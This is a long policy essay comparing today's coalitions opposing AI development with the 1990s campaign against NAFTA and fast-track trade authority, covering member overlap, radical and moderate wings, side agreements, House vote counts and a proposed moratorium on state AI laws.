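The AI opposition has no equivalent of the Citizens Trade Campaign so far, and its two most prominent member lists overlap little. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* carries the logos of 42 organizations, including SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television actors; the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage; and the safety activists of Pause AI. The other list, on Irreplaceable's page for an October 2026 protest, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, has 18 partners.

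| Kind of group | Trade coalition | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Freeze AI partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | AFL-CIO, Steelworkers, Teamsters | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | National Nurses United |
| Environmental groups | Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth | None | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders |
| Consumer advocates | Public Citizen | Public Citizen | Public Citizen |
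| Farm groups | National Farmers Union, National Family Farm Coalition | None | None |
| Religious groups | United Methodist Board of Church and Society | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | None |
| Students and young people | United Students Against Sweatshops | Design It For Us | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow |
| Conservative groups | Almost none | Institute for Family Studies | None |
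| Safety activists | Did not exist | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI | Evitable, Stop the AI Race |

The table lists only some of each coalition's members. Only Public Citizen, Evitable and the women's group UltraViolet are on both AI lists. The declaration has the larger unions and the conservatives but no major environmental organization, while the freeze campaign has environmentalists but only one union. In the trade coalition, the Steelworkers and the Sierra Club had belonged to the same body for years. A group may be absent from a list because nobody asked it to join, rather than because it refused. But unions supplied most of the trade coalition's money and environmentalists some of its most active members, so an alliance that has only one of the two lacks a major source of support.

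The declaration's 33 principles include the demand that humans stay in charge of AI, as NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported. The principles are broad enough for unions, parents' groups and churches to sign without agreeing on which problem matters most, much like the letters against the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

At the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon both attacked the corporate oligarchs behind AI, according to Robert Reich in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026). Reich was Bill Clinton's labor secretary during the NAFTA fight.

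Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. A treaty needs Beijing's cooperation, which a complete technology embargo would make harder to get. Curi thought the summit also showed the limits of the new alliance, because speakers agreed on the need for safeguards but not on what they should be.

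The trade coalition had a similar problem at Seattle. American unions wanted labor standards in the WTO's rules, and US officials set up a working group on them during the conference. Ministers from developing countries protested vehemently, according to the Wilson Center. Many governments in poorer countries saw such standards as a way to keep out their exports. Marchers could agree that the WTO was harmful, but the unions' remedy divided rich countries from poor ones.

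Bannon's presence on the stage is still a difference from the 1990s, when the two sides never built a joint organization against trade. But the assembly fits Levi and Murphy's description of an event coalition better than that of a lasting one, because speaking at a one-day conference doesn't commit anyone to pay for staff or support a partner's bill. The Future of Life Institute was behind both the declaration and the assembly, so the alliance depends heavily on one organization. Van Dyke and Amos warn that a much richer partner may control a coalition, or seem to, and that either can cause conflict.

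The review also describes how Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, Feminists for Life had increasing trouble finding partners. This didn't require either side to change its views. An election fought over immigration or abortion could likewise make it harder for the Institute for Family Studies to work with the progressives who signed the declaration.

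### Where the members' interests collide

The most immediate conflict is over data centers, which provide work for construction unions but which many residents and environmentalists want to stop. Construction unions and environmentalists were on the same side in the trade coalition. The Citizens Trade Campaign's members include the Carpenters, Bricklayers, Painters and Electrical Workers as well as the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth. Construction unions could oppose trade agreements with little risk to their members' jobs, because construction work can't be moved abroad, but opposing a data center costs their members wages.

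Some workers did act against their own industry's interest in trade. Dockworkers unload imports, and Boeing sells aircraft around the world. Yet on the day of the main Seattle march, about 9,000 dockworkers closed major West Coast ports for four to eight hours, and 700 to 800 union members at Boeing stopped work in sympathy, according to Lichbach. But they gave up at most a day's pay for a protest that was unlikely to stop trade, whereas an electricians' local that supported a county ban on data centers could be giving up years of work.

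The AFL-CIO is in an awkward position because it represents both electricians who build data centers and office workers whose jobs might be replaced by the software running in them. Its technology institute could sign a declaration about human control without choosing between the two groups. Food & Water Watch, a partner in the freeze campaign, wants to halt new data centers, and the AFL-CIO could hardly support that without a fight among its own members. The only union on the freeze list represents nurses, who do not build data centers.

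Artists and safety activists also disagree about whether money could settle the matter. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in October 2026, covers artists and writers whose work AI companies took without permission. It also profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student in Britain who has paused her degree to volunteer for PauseAI because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. A licensing deal might satisfy many of the artists, but it would not address her fear. It could even make her goal harder to reach, because companies that settled their copyright disputes would face one less legal threat.

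SAG-AFTRA has already made such deals. In January 2024 it signed an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, that let members license digital copies of their voices. A union that earns its members money this way has reason to want better terms from AI companies and less reason to want them to stop. SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration but is not a partner in the freeze campaign.

Shortly before the vote on NAFTA, Florida's sugar, citrus and vegetable growers dropped their opposition in a similar way, after the Clinton administration promised them protection from Mexican imports. The government could satisfy them without changing the agreement for anyone else. The artists' complaint could also be settled separately, with payments that would probably cost AI companies much less than a pause. Unions that want control over how employers use AI, or parents worried about chatbots, are harder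 to satisfy with a single payment, though a company could offer them other concessions.

The quarrel over extinction is partly about which harms deserve attention. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and several colleagues objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing. Cheng, who wrote the Huck article, shifts attention in a similar but milder way. After describing Rehman's fears, she tells readers to "forget killer robots" and asks what happens when machines take the jobs and billionaires take the profits.

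Irreplaceable tries to avoid choosing between warnings of extinction and complaints about AI's other harms. Its page quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The same page accuses the companies of stealing work, destroying jobs and wrecking the climate. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, another researcher, who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. His resignation fits badly with some critics' long-standing claim that talk of extinction is advertising for powerful products.

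Environmental groups were critical to the success of the Seattle protest, but Buttel and Gould observed that afterward the trade movement talked less about the environment and more about inequality and corporate power. They thought the movement would have to combine environmental and social concerns to succeed. AI safety activists could see their concerns lose prominence in the same way, since a growing movement will want to talk about what its new members care about, and for most people that is not extinction. They have one advantage over the environmentalists because they organize so much of the coalition themselves.

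A freeze would suit both unions and safety activists, since it would delay layoffs as well as more dangerous systems. They would find it harder to agree on a bill that required companies to give notice before replacing workers with AI but put no limit on how powerful the systems become. Unions would have good reason to support it, but safety activists would have to decide whether to help pass a law that didn't address their main fear. Unions would face the same choice over a bill that restricted only the most powerful models.

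## Radical and moderate wings

Environmental groups faced a choice of this kind in 1993, when the Clinton administration offered them a side agreement on the environment that left NAFTA itself unchanged. Six large groups decided the side agreement was reason enough to stop opposing NAFTA. Most of the others that took a position, including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace, kept trying to defeat it.

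A movement's moderate wing bargains for changes to a policy, while its radical wing rejects the policy or uses disruptive tactics. The Sierra Club belonged to the radical wing on NAFTA only because it rejected the agreement. It lobbied, bought advertisements and went to court, which are conventional tactics for a Washington organization.

### How the environmental movement split

U.S. President George H. W. Bush and Mexican President Carlos Salinas announced in June 1990 that they planned to negotiate a trade agreement. Few American environmental groups knew much about trade or Mexico. *Cooperation and Polarization Beyond Borders* (Hogenboom 1996) describes the next eleven months as a period of exploration, in which groups that later became opponents often worked together. They agreed that the talks were too secret, that each country should assess the environmental effects, and that common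 standards should be minimums, not maximums.

Bush needed Congress to extend fast track, and its members were taking these complaints seriously, so on May 1, 1991, he sent them a set of environmental commitments. NAFTA would include a few environmental provisions, and the United States and Mexico would deal with most of their other environmental problems separately. The moderates accepted this, and a few months later the administration gave some of them seats on its trade advisory committees. The groups that rejected the commitments stayed outside. Hogenboom traces the lasting split to May 1991.

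The groups already differed in ways that made a split likely. The moderates had good contacts in government, and some, such as the National Wildlife Federation and the World Wildlife Fund, relied on donations from companies that stood to gain from NAFTA. The moderates also believed growth would help pay for conservation in Mexico. Their critics had large memberships but poor access to officials, and thought freer trade would mostly make corporations more powerful, so they looked for allies among unions, farmers and human rights groups.

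*Trade Battles* (Kay and Evans, 2018) reconstructs the campaign from archives and more than 215 interviews with negotiators, officials and activists. Its chapter on June 1991 to December 1992, *Mobilizing Public and Legislative Hostility against NAFTA*, distinguishes insiders, who lobbied, from outsiders, who built public pressure. The AFL-CIO's headquarters and some environmentalists worked mainly as insiders. Many unions and most environmental organizations held rallies and forums and appeared in the media in over 100 cities. Kay and Evans credit this pressure with bringing about the side agreements. Their earlier article, *How Environmentalists "Greened" Trade Policy* (2008), explains why such pressure could work. Environmentalists had little influence over trade negotiators but a good deal in Congress, whose support the negotiators needed.

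Bill Clinton avoided taking a position on NAFTA for most of the 1992 campaign. In October he said he would support it if side agreements on labor, the environment and sudden surges of imports were added. Once elected, he agreed not to reopen the text that Bush had signed, so anyone seeking further concessions could win them only in the side agreements.

On May 4, 1993, seven environmental groups wrote to the administration about NAFTA. Five of them endorsed the result on September 15, relying partly on verbal promises, according to a review of the side agreement by Kelly, an environmental analyst in Texas. Conservation International joined them at an event with Vice President Al Gore. The Nature Conservancy signed the letter but not the endorsement. Defenders of Wildlife, which had pledged in May to support NAFTA if the protections were good enough, decided they were not and joined the opposition,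 according to Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement* (1993).

| Position in the fall of 1993 | Groups |
|---|---|
| For NAFTA with the side agreement | National Wildlife Federation, World Wildlife Fund, National Audubon Society, Environmental Defense Fund, Natural Resources Defense Council, Conservation International |
| Against | Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace, Defenders of Wildlife, Humane Society of the United States, Public Citizen, about 300 local groups |
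| On neither side | League of Conservation Voters, Wilderness Society |

Public Citizen and two other plaintiffs also sued to stop NAFTA. A judge ordered the administration to produce an environmental impact statement, which would have taken years, but an appeals court reversed the order on September 24.

The argument between the wings was partly about money. NAFTA's supporters pointed to an $8 billion plan for cleaning up the Mexican border, where Ciudad Juárez was putting about 55 million gallons of raw sewage into the Rio Grande every day. Opponents said the job would cost at least $21 billion. Pete Emerson of the Environmental Defense Fund replied that defeating NAFTA would leave "all the same problems and none of the tools to deal with them" (Los Angeles Times, *Environmentalists Split on Trade Pact Pollution Impact*, 1993). Kelly told the newspaper that she recognized the benefits for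 the border, but her organization opposed NAFTA because trade panels would meet in secret and she thought environmental rules worked only when the public could see what was going on.

Whether Emerson was right depended on what would happen if Congress voted no. William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under Bush, mocked opponents who said they were only against "this NAFTA", because he did not expect another one. Another agreement did eventually come, but it did not take effect until 2020. The opponents were asking people along the border to wait for a better deal when nobody knew how long that would take.

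Unlike the American moderates, a moderate union of more than 30 Mexican environmental groups refused to support NAFTA, even after spending two years drafting proposals for their government to adopt. The union objected that the side agreement allowed fines or even trade restrictions against a country that failed to enforce its own laws, and it expected the United States to use them against Mexico for commercial reasons. Meanwhile, American environmentalists were complaining that the penalties were too weak.

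### The unions and the House vote

The AFL-CIO declined to take part in the talks on the labor side agreement, and the administration had largely given up on winning it over. According to Graubart's *Legalizing Transnational Activism* (2008), Clinton's team pushed harder for a strong environmental body because several environmental groups were open to a deal. The unions would have needed concessions that Canada, Mexico and many House Republicans would never have accepted. Mexico's ruling party did not want an outside body investigating its arrangements with friendly unions, so it insisted that violations of the rights to organize and bargain collectively be exempt from fines.

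Republicans limited the side agreements because Clinton needed votes from both parties to pass NAFTA. The Heritage Foundation's *NAFTA and the Side Agreements* warned that the concessions he needed to win Democratic votes could lose him Republican ones, since many Republicans would back NAFTA only if he did not go "too far".

About a week before the House voted on NAFTA on November 17, 1993, the administration was still 30 votes short, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NAFTA Final Approval Assured in Wake of House Vote* (1993). NAFTA passed by 234 to 200. Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favor and Democrats 156 to 102 against, so a Democratic president won with mostly Republican votes. The only independent in the House, Bernie Sanders, voted no. If 17 supporters had voted no, NAFTA would have failed on a tie.

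House members got other concessions for their votes besides the environmental side agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *House Passes NAFTA, 234-200* (1993) lists protection for peanuts, sugar beets, textiles and home appliances. To secure the vote of one Florida Republican, Mexico promised to extradite a man accused of rape in California. Thomas Donahue, the AFL-CIO's second-ranking officer, blamed labor's defeat on "an orgy of deal-making" and said unions would find it hard to support the reelection of lawmakers who had voted against them.

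Lee (2023), in *Environmental issue linkage as an electoral advantage*, used surveys that tracked House members' positions during the negotiation of the environmental deal to test whether it changed votes. Members with pro-environmental records in safe seats tended to withdraw their support for NAFTA once they saw the deal, while support among those in competitive seats grew toward the final vote. Lee found little evidence that the deal reassured members whose districts faced competition from imports. The most likely explanation is that members at risk of losing their seats could use the deal, and the six groups' endorsement, as an answer to voters who cared about the environment, while members in safe seats did not need one.

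Lee's results don't support the simple claim that the moderates delivered the majority. *Institution Building within the NAFTA Context* (Hinojosa-Ojeda, 1999) does make that claim, crediting environmental and Latino groups with deciding a close vote. But if the deal lost some green votes and gained others, its net effect could have been small. Its larger effect may have been on Clinton, who had made side agreements a condition of supporting NAFTA and could hardly have asked Democrats to vote for it without them.

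### What the side agreements delivered

Both agreements let private citizens complain that a government was failing to enforce its own laws. Environmental groups petitioned an independent secretariat, which could investigate and publish its findings. Unions had to file with an office in the labor department of one of the other two countries, which reviewed the accused government's conduct. The findings were not binding. Governments could bring cases against each other that might end in fines, but only after long attempts to agree on a plan. Under the labor agreement, fines were possible only for failures to enforce laws on health and safety, child labor and minimum wages.

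Graubart, who wrote the first full study of these petitions, judges them more favorably than most activists do. After one labor petition, the state of Washington hired more staff to enforce health and safety rules for migrant workers, and a large packing company let its workers join the Teamsters by signing cards, without a formal election. After other petitions, Mexico told factory workers near the border about the law against firing pregnant women, and several American companies stopped testing for pregnancy. An environmental petition led Canada to adopt a water plan, with penalties, to protect fish from hydroelectric dams.

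Petitioners did best when they won a favorable finding and also ran a political campaign around it. The petition gave them an official document and some press attention, and the campaign supplied the pressure. This suggests the side agreements mostly helped groups that were already strong enough to embarrass a government. Kay's *NAFTA and the Politics of Labor Transnationalism* describes a similar benefit for a few American and Mexican unions, which had regarded NAFTA as a threat but used its institutions to organize together across the border.

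The failures were mostly in enforcement. By 2008 no government had tried to use the sanctions in either agreement. A Mexican negotiator had foreseen this, noting with satisfaction that the procedure was "extremely long". But foreign investors could take a government to a binding tribunal under NAFTA itself. Graubart adds that the labor petitions became somewhat less promising after 2000.

NAFTA may also have hurt the environmental cause in Congress, which the side agreements could not prevent. *Free Trade and the Formation of Environmental Policy* (Cherniwchan and Najjar 2025) found that cuts in American tariffs under NAFTA reduced support for environmental bills in the House during the 1990s. Republican incumbents in affected districts became less supportive, and some Democrats who had backed NAFTA lost support among voters. If the estimates are right, the six groups helped pass an agreement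 that later lost them votes on their own bills.

The insiders take the episode as proof that bargaining works. They won the first trade agreement with an environmental body attached, and they argue that without them the same trade would have gone ahead with no petitions. The outsiders reply that the endorsement gave nervous members of Congress cover to vote yes and that the governments never meant to enforce the side agreement. The Sierra Club and its allies reviewed NAFTA's first twenty years in a report covered by Common Dreams (2014) and called the environmental damage the "inevitable results" of a trade model that favored corporate profits.

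The insiders' later conduct supports the outsiders' case. When Clinton asked for fast track again in 1997, environmental groups that had supported NAFTA withdrew their backing, which Hinojosa-Ojeda attributes to weak follow-through on the side agreements. The Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the six endorsers in 1993, later signed the joint statement *Replacing NAFTA*, which said NAFTA had harmed communities in all three countries for more than two decades. In December 2019 it joined the Sierra Club in urging Congress to reject the USMCA (Sierra Club, *Top Environmental Organizations Oppose Trump's NAFTA 2.0*, 2019). The AFL-CIO endorsed the agreement that same month. Unions had become the insiders because the new labor terms were worth having, and environmentalists were now united in opposition.

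But the petitions would have been weaker still, or absent, without the outsiders. Hogenboom argues that the moderates could get concessions only because their critics had left the administration without a secure majority. John Audley, who ran the Sierra Club's trade program until shortly before the vote, reached the same conclusion in his study *Green Politics and Global Trade*. He found that trade officials let environmental groups into the negotiations when some of them threatened the treaty by allying with labor. Hinojosa-Ojeda calls this "good cop/bad cop". The outsiders supplied much of the pressure, but the side agreements mainly reflected what the moderates had asked for.

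### The radical flank effect

The NAFTA case is an example of a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing strengthens or weakens the support and bargaining power of its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988). Many people believed that Black radicals had damaged the civil rights movement by alarming white supporters. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990), Haines tested this belief by looking at outside funding for civil rights organizations, including money from foundations, corporations, churches and the government.

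Haines found that donations to moderate groups rose as radicals became more prominent in the 1960s, most steeply late in the decade, after the urban riots and the turn to Black Power. Donations should have fallen if the radicals had discredited the whole movement. The more militant organizations lost much of their outside support. Donors seem to have funded moderates partly because they feared the radicals. Donations are a good measure of what elites were willing to do but a poor one of what ordinary voters thought, and Haines could not observe what moderates would have received without the riots.

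An experiment can avoid that last difficulty by showing some people a radical group and others a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) did this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, with 2,772 people in two online studies, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Each participant read about two invented organizations, one after the other. The researchers varied the first organization's aims and tactics separately, and kept the second, moderate one the same for everyone.

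In the climate study, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend one of its events or sign its petition from 48.9 to 53.1. After reading about stone throwing, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and therefore supported them more. The gains are statistically reliable but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, so answers in the two conditions overlapped almost entirely.

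Radical aims did not help the moderates in the climate study. In the animal rights study, people who read about a group that wanted to end all use of animal products identified slightly more with the moderate group but did not support it more. Radical aims hurt the group that held them, cutting its support from 4.5 to 2.5 in the animal rights study, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused.

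Neither study found that radical tactics reduced support for the cause itself, such as climate policy. But participants read about the two organizations within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and no hostile politician was telling them the organizations were the same. Simpson and colleagues point out that opponents who succeeded in linking the two organizations could reduce or reverse the benefit.

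Other experiments find less of a gain. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two. In one, on a British campaign about university catering, the moderates gained support. In the other, on an American campaign against fracking, the only effect was that the radicals lost support. Six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, which share two authors with the 2022 studies, found that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement that used it. Surveys conducted around a week of motorway blockades near London in 2022 found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil, the group responsible, also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group on this issue.

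The campaign against NAFTA fits these experiments badly. Its radical wing had radical aims but mostly ordinary tactics, a combination that did not make moderates more popular in either study. It did, however, have the ability to defeat a bill. A radical wing can therefore help moderates in two largely separate ways. Its tactics can make them look reasonable to the public, or it can use votes to threaten something that officials badly want. The second way helped moderates much more in 1993, and it worked only because Clinton needed Congress to pass something.

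### The wings of the AI opposition

Among safety activists, the radical wing wants AI companies to stop. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. PauseAI also wants a treaty. Most of these activists have radical aims but use conventional methods, as the Sierra Club did on NAFTA. Going by the experiments, their demands alone will do little to make moderate groups more popular.

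The moderate wing negotiates over bills. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a narrower law, which requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its supporters can say that they got a first law passed, and that the tougher bill made it look modest. People who want AI development stopped can answer that publishing a plan does not oblige a company to have a good one. Like Emerson and Kelly, the two sides disagree about whether a weak law makes a stronger one easier or harder to pass later.

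Some people with the same fears work inside the AI companies, and the NAFTA fight had no close counterpart to them. The nearest were the environmental groups that took seats on the trade advisory committees, which gained information and access but also made the process look more respectable. Of the two Anthropic researchers whose warnings Irreplaceable quotes, Evan Hubinger has stayed and Jacob Coxon has resigned. Researchers who stay may catch a dangerous flaw that nobody outside could have found. They also help their employer recruit and reassure legislators. Their salaries, and usually shares, depend on the company's success, which invites the suspicion that Mexican groups had of American groups with corporate donors. In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop. Anthropic was the company best known for its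 concern about safety, and its staff were the most likely to agree with him about the danger.

Insiders at a company can threaten to refuse work, leave or tell the public what they have seen. These threats matter most when many people make them together, but most resignations so far have been individual. Insiders cannot deliver votes in Congress, so they cannot trade an endorsement for a concession as the six environmental groups did.

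A few people have been accused of going beyond blockades to threats and violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that had blocked the company's doors. Stop AI said it had already expelled him, after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and had warned the police. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the suspect had taken part in its public online chat, and opponents used the connection against the movement.

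Condemning violence quickly is morally right, and Simpson and colleagues expect it also to protect moderates, since public separation should sharpen the contrast between them and the attacker. That separation may be harder for AI safety activists than it was for the fictional climate group in the experiments. Safety activists tell the public that a few named companies may kill everyone, and an opponent can argue that an attack follows from that message even when every organization rejects the attack. The experiments give safety activists no reason to think violence would help them. The measured gain was about four points on a survey taken minutes after participants read about property damage and stones thrown at cars, and nobody has tested how an attack on a person's home affects a movement's allies in a legislature.

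### What a side agreement on AI would look like

The closest counterpart to NAFTA's side agreements is a set of protections attached to a federal law that preempts state rules on AI. The companies that want preemption need Congress to pass something, as Clinton did in 1993, so opponents can demand concessions. Opponents have no such leverage to win a treaty banning superintelligence, because no president currently needs their votes for one.

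Congress came close to such a bargain in June 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws because her state had a law protecting musicians from imitation by AI. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on the shortened version, with exceptions for some state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The exceptions were for particular groups with a strong complaint, much like the protection that Florida's growers had obtained from Clinton. But child safety advocates and others objected that the remaining restrictions could still undo the laws they cared about. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and moved to strike the whole moratorium. Hardly any organization that the exceptions were meant to satisfy would vouch for the deal, whereas six large groups had vouched for the side agreement in 1993.

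Moderates who accept such a deal would also give up more than environmentalists did. NAFTA's side agreements added a petition process to existing domestic law, though critics feared that the main agreement would weaken that law. A preemption bill removes state laws from the start, so its federal protections would be a gain only if they were better than the rules they replaced. Reilly's warning that there would be no next chance is a weak argument for accepting a domestic statute, because the industry can make another offer. The argument is stronger for people who think dangerous AI is only a few years away.

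The petition record suggests that moderates should look most closely at a bill's enforcement clauses. NAFTA's environmental agreement listed high standards and allowed fines, but only a government could start the process that led to them, and none did. A federal AI law enforced only by an agency under the president would have the same weakness whenever the president favored rapid development. If states, unions or injured people could sue, enforcement would not depend on the president's cooperation. Companies would probably fight that clause harder than any safety standard, so even activists who expect to settle have a use for the radical wing. As in 1993, moderates are unlikely to win the clause unless others in the coalition are able and willing to vote down the whole bill.

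## Winning and losing votes in legislatures

Between 1997 and 2005 the trade coalition fought five major trade bills in the House of Representatives. It stopped two and lost on the other three, twice by three votes or fewer.

### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

A bill has to pass every stage to become law, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of them. It must get through committees, a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, an agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. As an illustration, if a bill has an 80% chance at each of those five stages, it becomes law about one time in three. Opponents who cut its chance at a single stage from 80% to 40% halve the overall chance to 16%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 41%. In practice the stages are not really independent, because a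 popular bill tends to do well at all of them.

Fast track barred amendments to trade agreements and also removed most of these obstacles. Committees had to release an agreement by a deadline, and senators could not filibuster it. But presidents first needed Congress to pass an ordinary bill granting fast track, and the authority expired after a few years. Opponents who defeated that bill held up every agreement that depended on it. They concentrated on the House because the Senate reliably favored free trade.

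Which side had to find a majority also mattered. In 1991 the law extended fast track unless the House or Senate voted to disapprove, and both voted against disapproval. The authority had lapsed by 1997, so Bill Clinton needed a majority to renew it.

### Two defeats for fast track

Clinton wanted to extend NAFTA to Chile and then negotiate with other countries in Latin America and Asia. *Contesting Globalization* (Shoch 2000) describes how he failed. The White House expected little trouble from John Sweeney, the AFL-CIO's new president, because he came from a service workers' union that cared less about imports. But the industrial unions pressed him, and in February 1997 the federation came out against any extension of NAFTA without provisions to raise foreign wages and labor standards. Clinton postponed his bill from the spring, partly to protect Al Gore's union support for the 2000 election,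 and announced it on September 16.

Union members sent Congress hundreds of thousands of letters and postcards, and the AFL-CIO spent about $2 million on advertising in 20 districts. Labor leaders told Democrats that anyone who voted yes could expect no volunteers or money in 1998. House leaders postponed the vote twice, and Clinton withdrew the fast-track bill in November. No president had failed to get this authority since fast track began in 1974.

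President Clinton was probably 4 to 15 House votes short when he sought fast-track trade authority in 1997. Informal tallies gave him 70% to 75% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats, or between 203 and 214 of the 218 votes he needed. Seventeen of the Democrats against him had voted for NAFTA, and their votes alone could have given him a majority.

Shoch thinks money did the most to persuade Democrats. After Republicans took Congress in 1994, business donors moved toward the new majority, and labor's share of political action committee donations to House Democratic candidates rose from about 36% to 48%. A Democrat who had backed NAFTA reportedly told a Clinton aide, "This is a $200,000 vote for me." Clinton's promises were also less credible than in 1993, because he had not delivered most of the favors he promised in exchange for NAFTA votes.

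Money explains why some Democrats switched better than it explains the size of the opposition. NAFTA had 102 Democratic votes and fast track had about 43, but fewer than a third of the lost votes came from members who changed sides. Most of the rest had come from Democrats who had since left the House, many of them southern moderates who retired or lost in 1994 and 1996. Unions helped choose some of their replacements by campaigning heavily in 1996, and only 23% of the new Democrats planned to support fast track.

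House Speaker Newt Gingrich brought up a Republican version the next year, and it lost 180 to 243 on September 25, 1998, with only 29 Democrats voting yes. Elections were six weeks away and candidates had already received most of their donations, so unions relied more on the threat that discouraged members would stay home. This victory was easier because the White House did not want the vote and Gingrich had called it partly to embarrass Democrats in farm districts.

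### China, fast track again and Central America

| House vote | Date | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track | September 25, 1998 | 180 | 243 | 29 | 151 |
| Normal trade relations with China | May 24, 2000 | 237 | 197 | 73 | 164 |
| Fast track, first House vote | December 6, 2001 | 215 | 214 | 21 | 194 |
| Fast track, final text | July 27, 2002 | 215 | 212 | 25 | 190 |
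| Central American agreement | July 28, 2005 | 217 | 215 | 15 | 202 |

The unions fought the China bill as hard as any, with rallies, lobbying and warnings to Democrats, but 73 Democrats voted for it. China already received low tariffs from year to year and would join the WTO whatever Congress did, so a no vote would mainly have kept American exporters from getting the concessions China had made. Two House members, Democrat Sander Levin and Republican Doug Bereuter, added a commission to monitor human rights in China and a safeguard against import surges. Nervous Democrats could cite these additions to defend a yes vote, as others had cited NAFTA's side agreements.

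Labor's share of House Democrats' committee donations also slipped, to 43.6% in the 1998 campaign. In the first half of 1999, business split its donations equally between the two parties' House campaign committees, after giving 63% to the Republican committee the year before. Shoch, writing before the China vote, expected these changes to weaken Democratic opposition to trade bills. The Senate approved the China bill in September 2000 by 83 to 15.

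George W. Bush asked for fast track in 2001. Unions and environmental groups kept nearly all the Democrats opposed, but Republicans who had voted against Clinton now had a president of their own party, and his trade representative, Robert Zoellick, presented trade as part of the answer to the September 11 attacks. The share of voting Republicans in favor rose from 68% in 1998 to 89%, but leaders still had to keep the vote open while they looked for the last few votes. Jim DeMint, a Republican from the textile state of South Carolina, voted yes after they promised him a rule that Caribbean clothing makers must use fabric dyed and finished in the United States.

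Democrats, who controlled the Senate, got more aid for workers displaced by trade into the final bill, including a tax credit toward health insurance. The Senate passed it on August 1, 2002, by 64 to 34. Unions had wanted enforceable labor standards in every trade agreement, but besides the extra aid they got a negotiating goal that mainly covered whether each country enforced its own labor laws.

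The agreement covered five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. American sugar growers joined the unions against it, and only 15 House Democrats supported it. Republican leaders held a 15-minute vote open for about an hour, until after midnight. Robin Hayes, a Republican from a North Carolina textile district, switched to yes after the leaders promised action on Chinese clothing imports. A single switch from yes to no would have tied the vote and defeated the agreement.

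The coalition's lobbying thus swayed Democrats but hardly changed the outcome of votes after 2000. It had almost no way to punish Republicans, who did not depend on union money or volunteers, and Republicans from textile districts exchanged their votes for protection for that industry alone.

### How officials closed access after NAFTA

The coalition mostly tried to defeat these bills outright, and Kay and Evans argue that government officials had left it little choice. They found that the campaign against NAFTA so alarmed later administrations that they closed many of the channels activists had used to influence the agreement. The public had less access and input, so activists could no longer improve the texts.

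*The Value of Democratic Debate about International Trade Agreements*, a Scholars Strategy Network brief based on Kay's research, gives two examples of secrecy in negotiations. The Clinton administration tried to negotiate the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in secret between 1995 and 1997. The Obama administration later classified its working documents for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which, according to the brief, violated a 2002 disclosure law. Members of Congress could read the partnership's text only in a guarded room.

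Kay and Evans are probably right that secrecy hardened the opposition. It gave environmentalists and consumer groups another reason to reject an agreement, and it deprived officials of the support of moderates who might have endorsed a deal they had shaped. But NAFTA is not a very open baseline for this comparison, since environmental groups complained about secrecy in those talks too. Fast track would also have pushed activists toward all-or-nothing opposition under any administration, and the AFL-CIO refused to take part in the 1993 labor talks even though it had access.

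### The fight over preemption

Backers of the moratorium on state AI laws also tried to avoid a separate debate by putting it in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and which most Republicans felt bound to support. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

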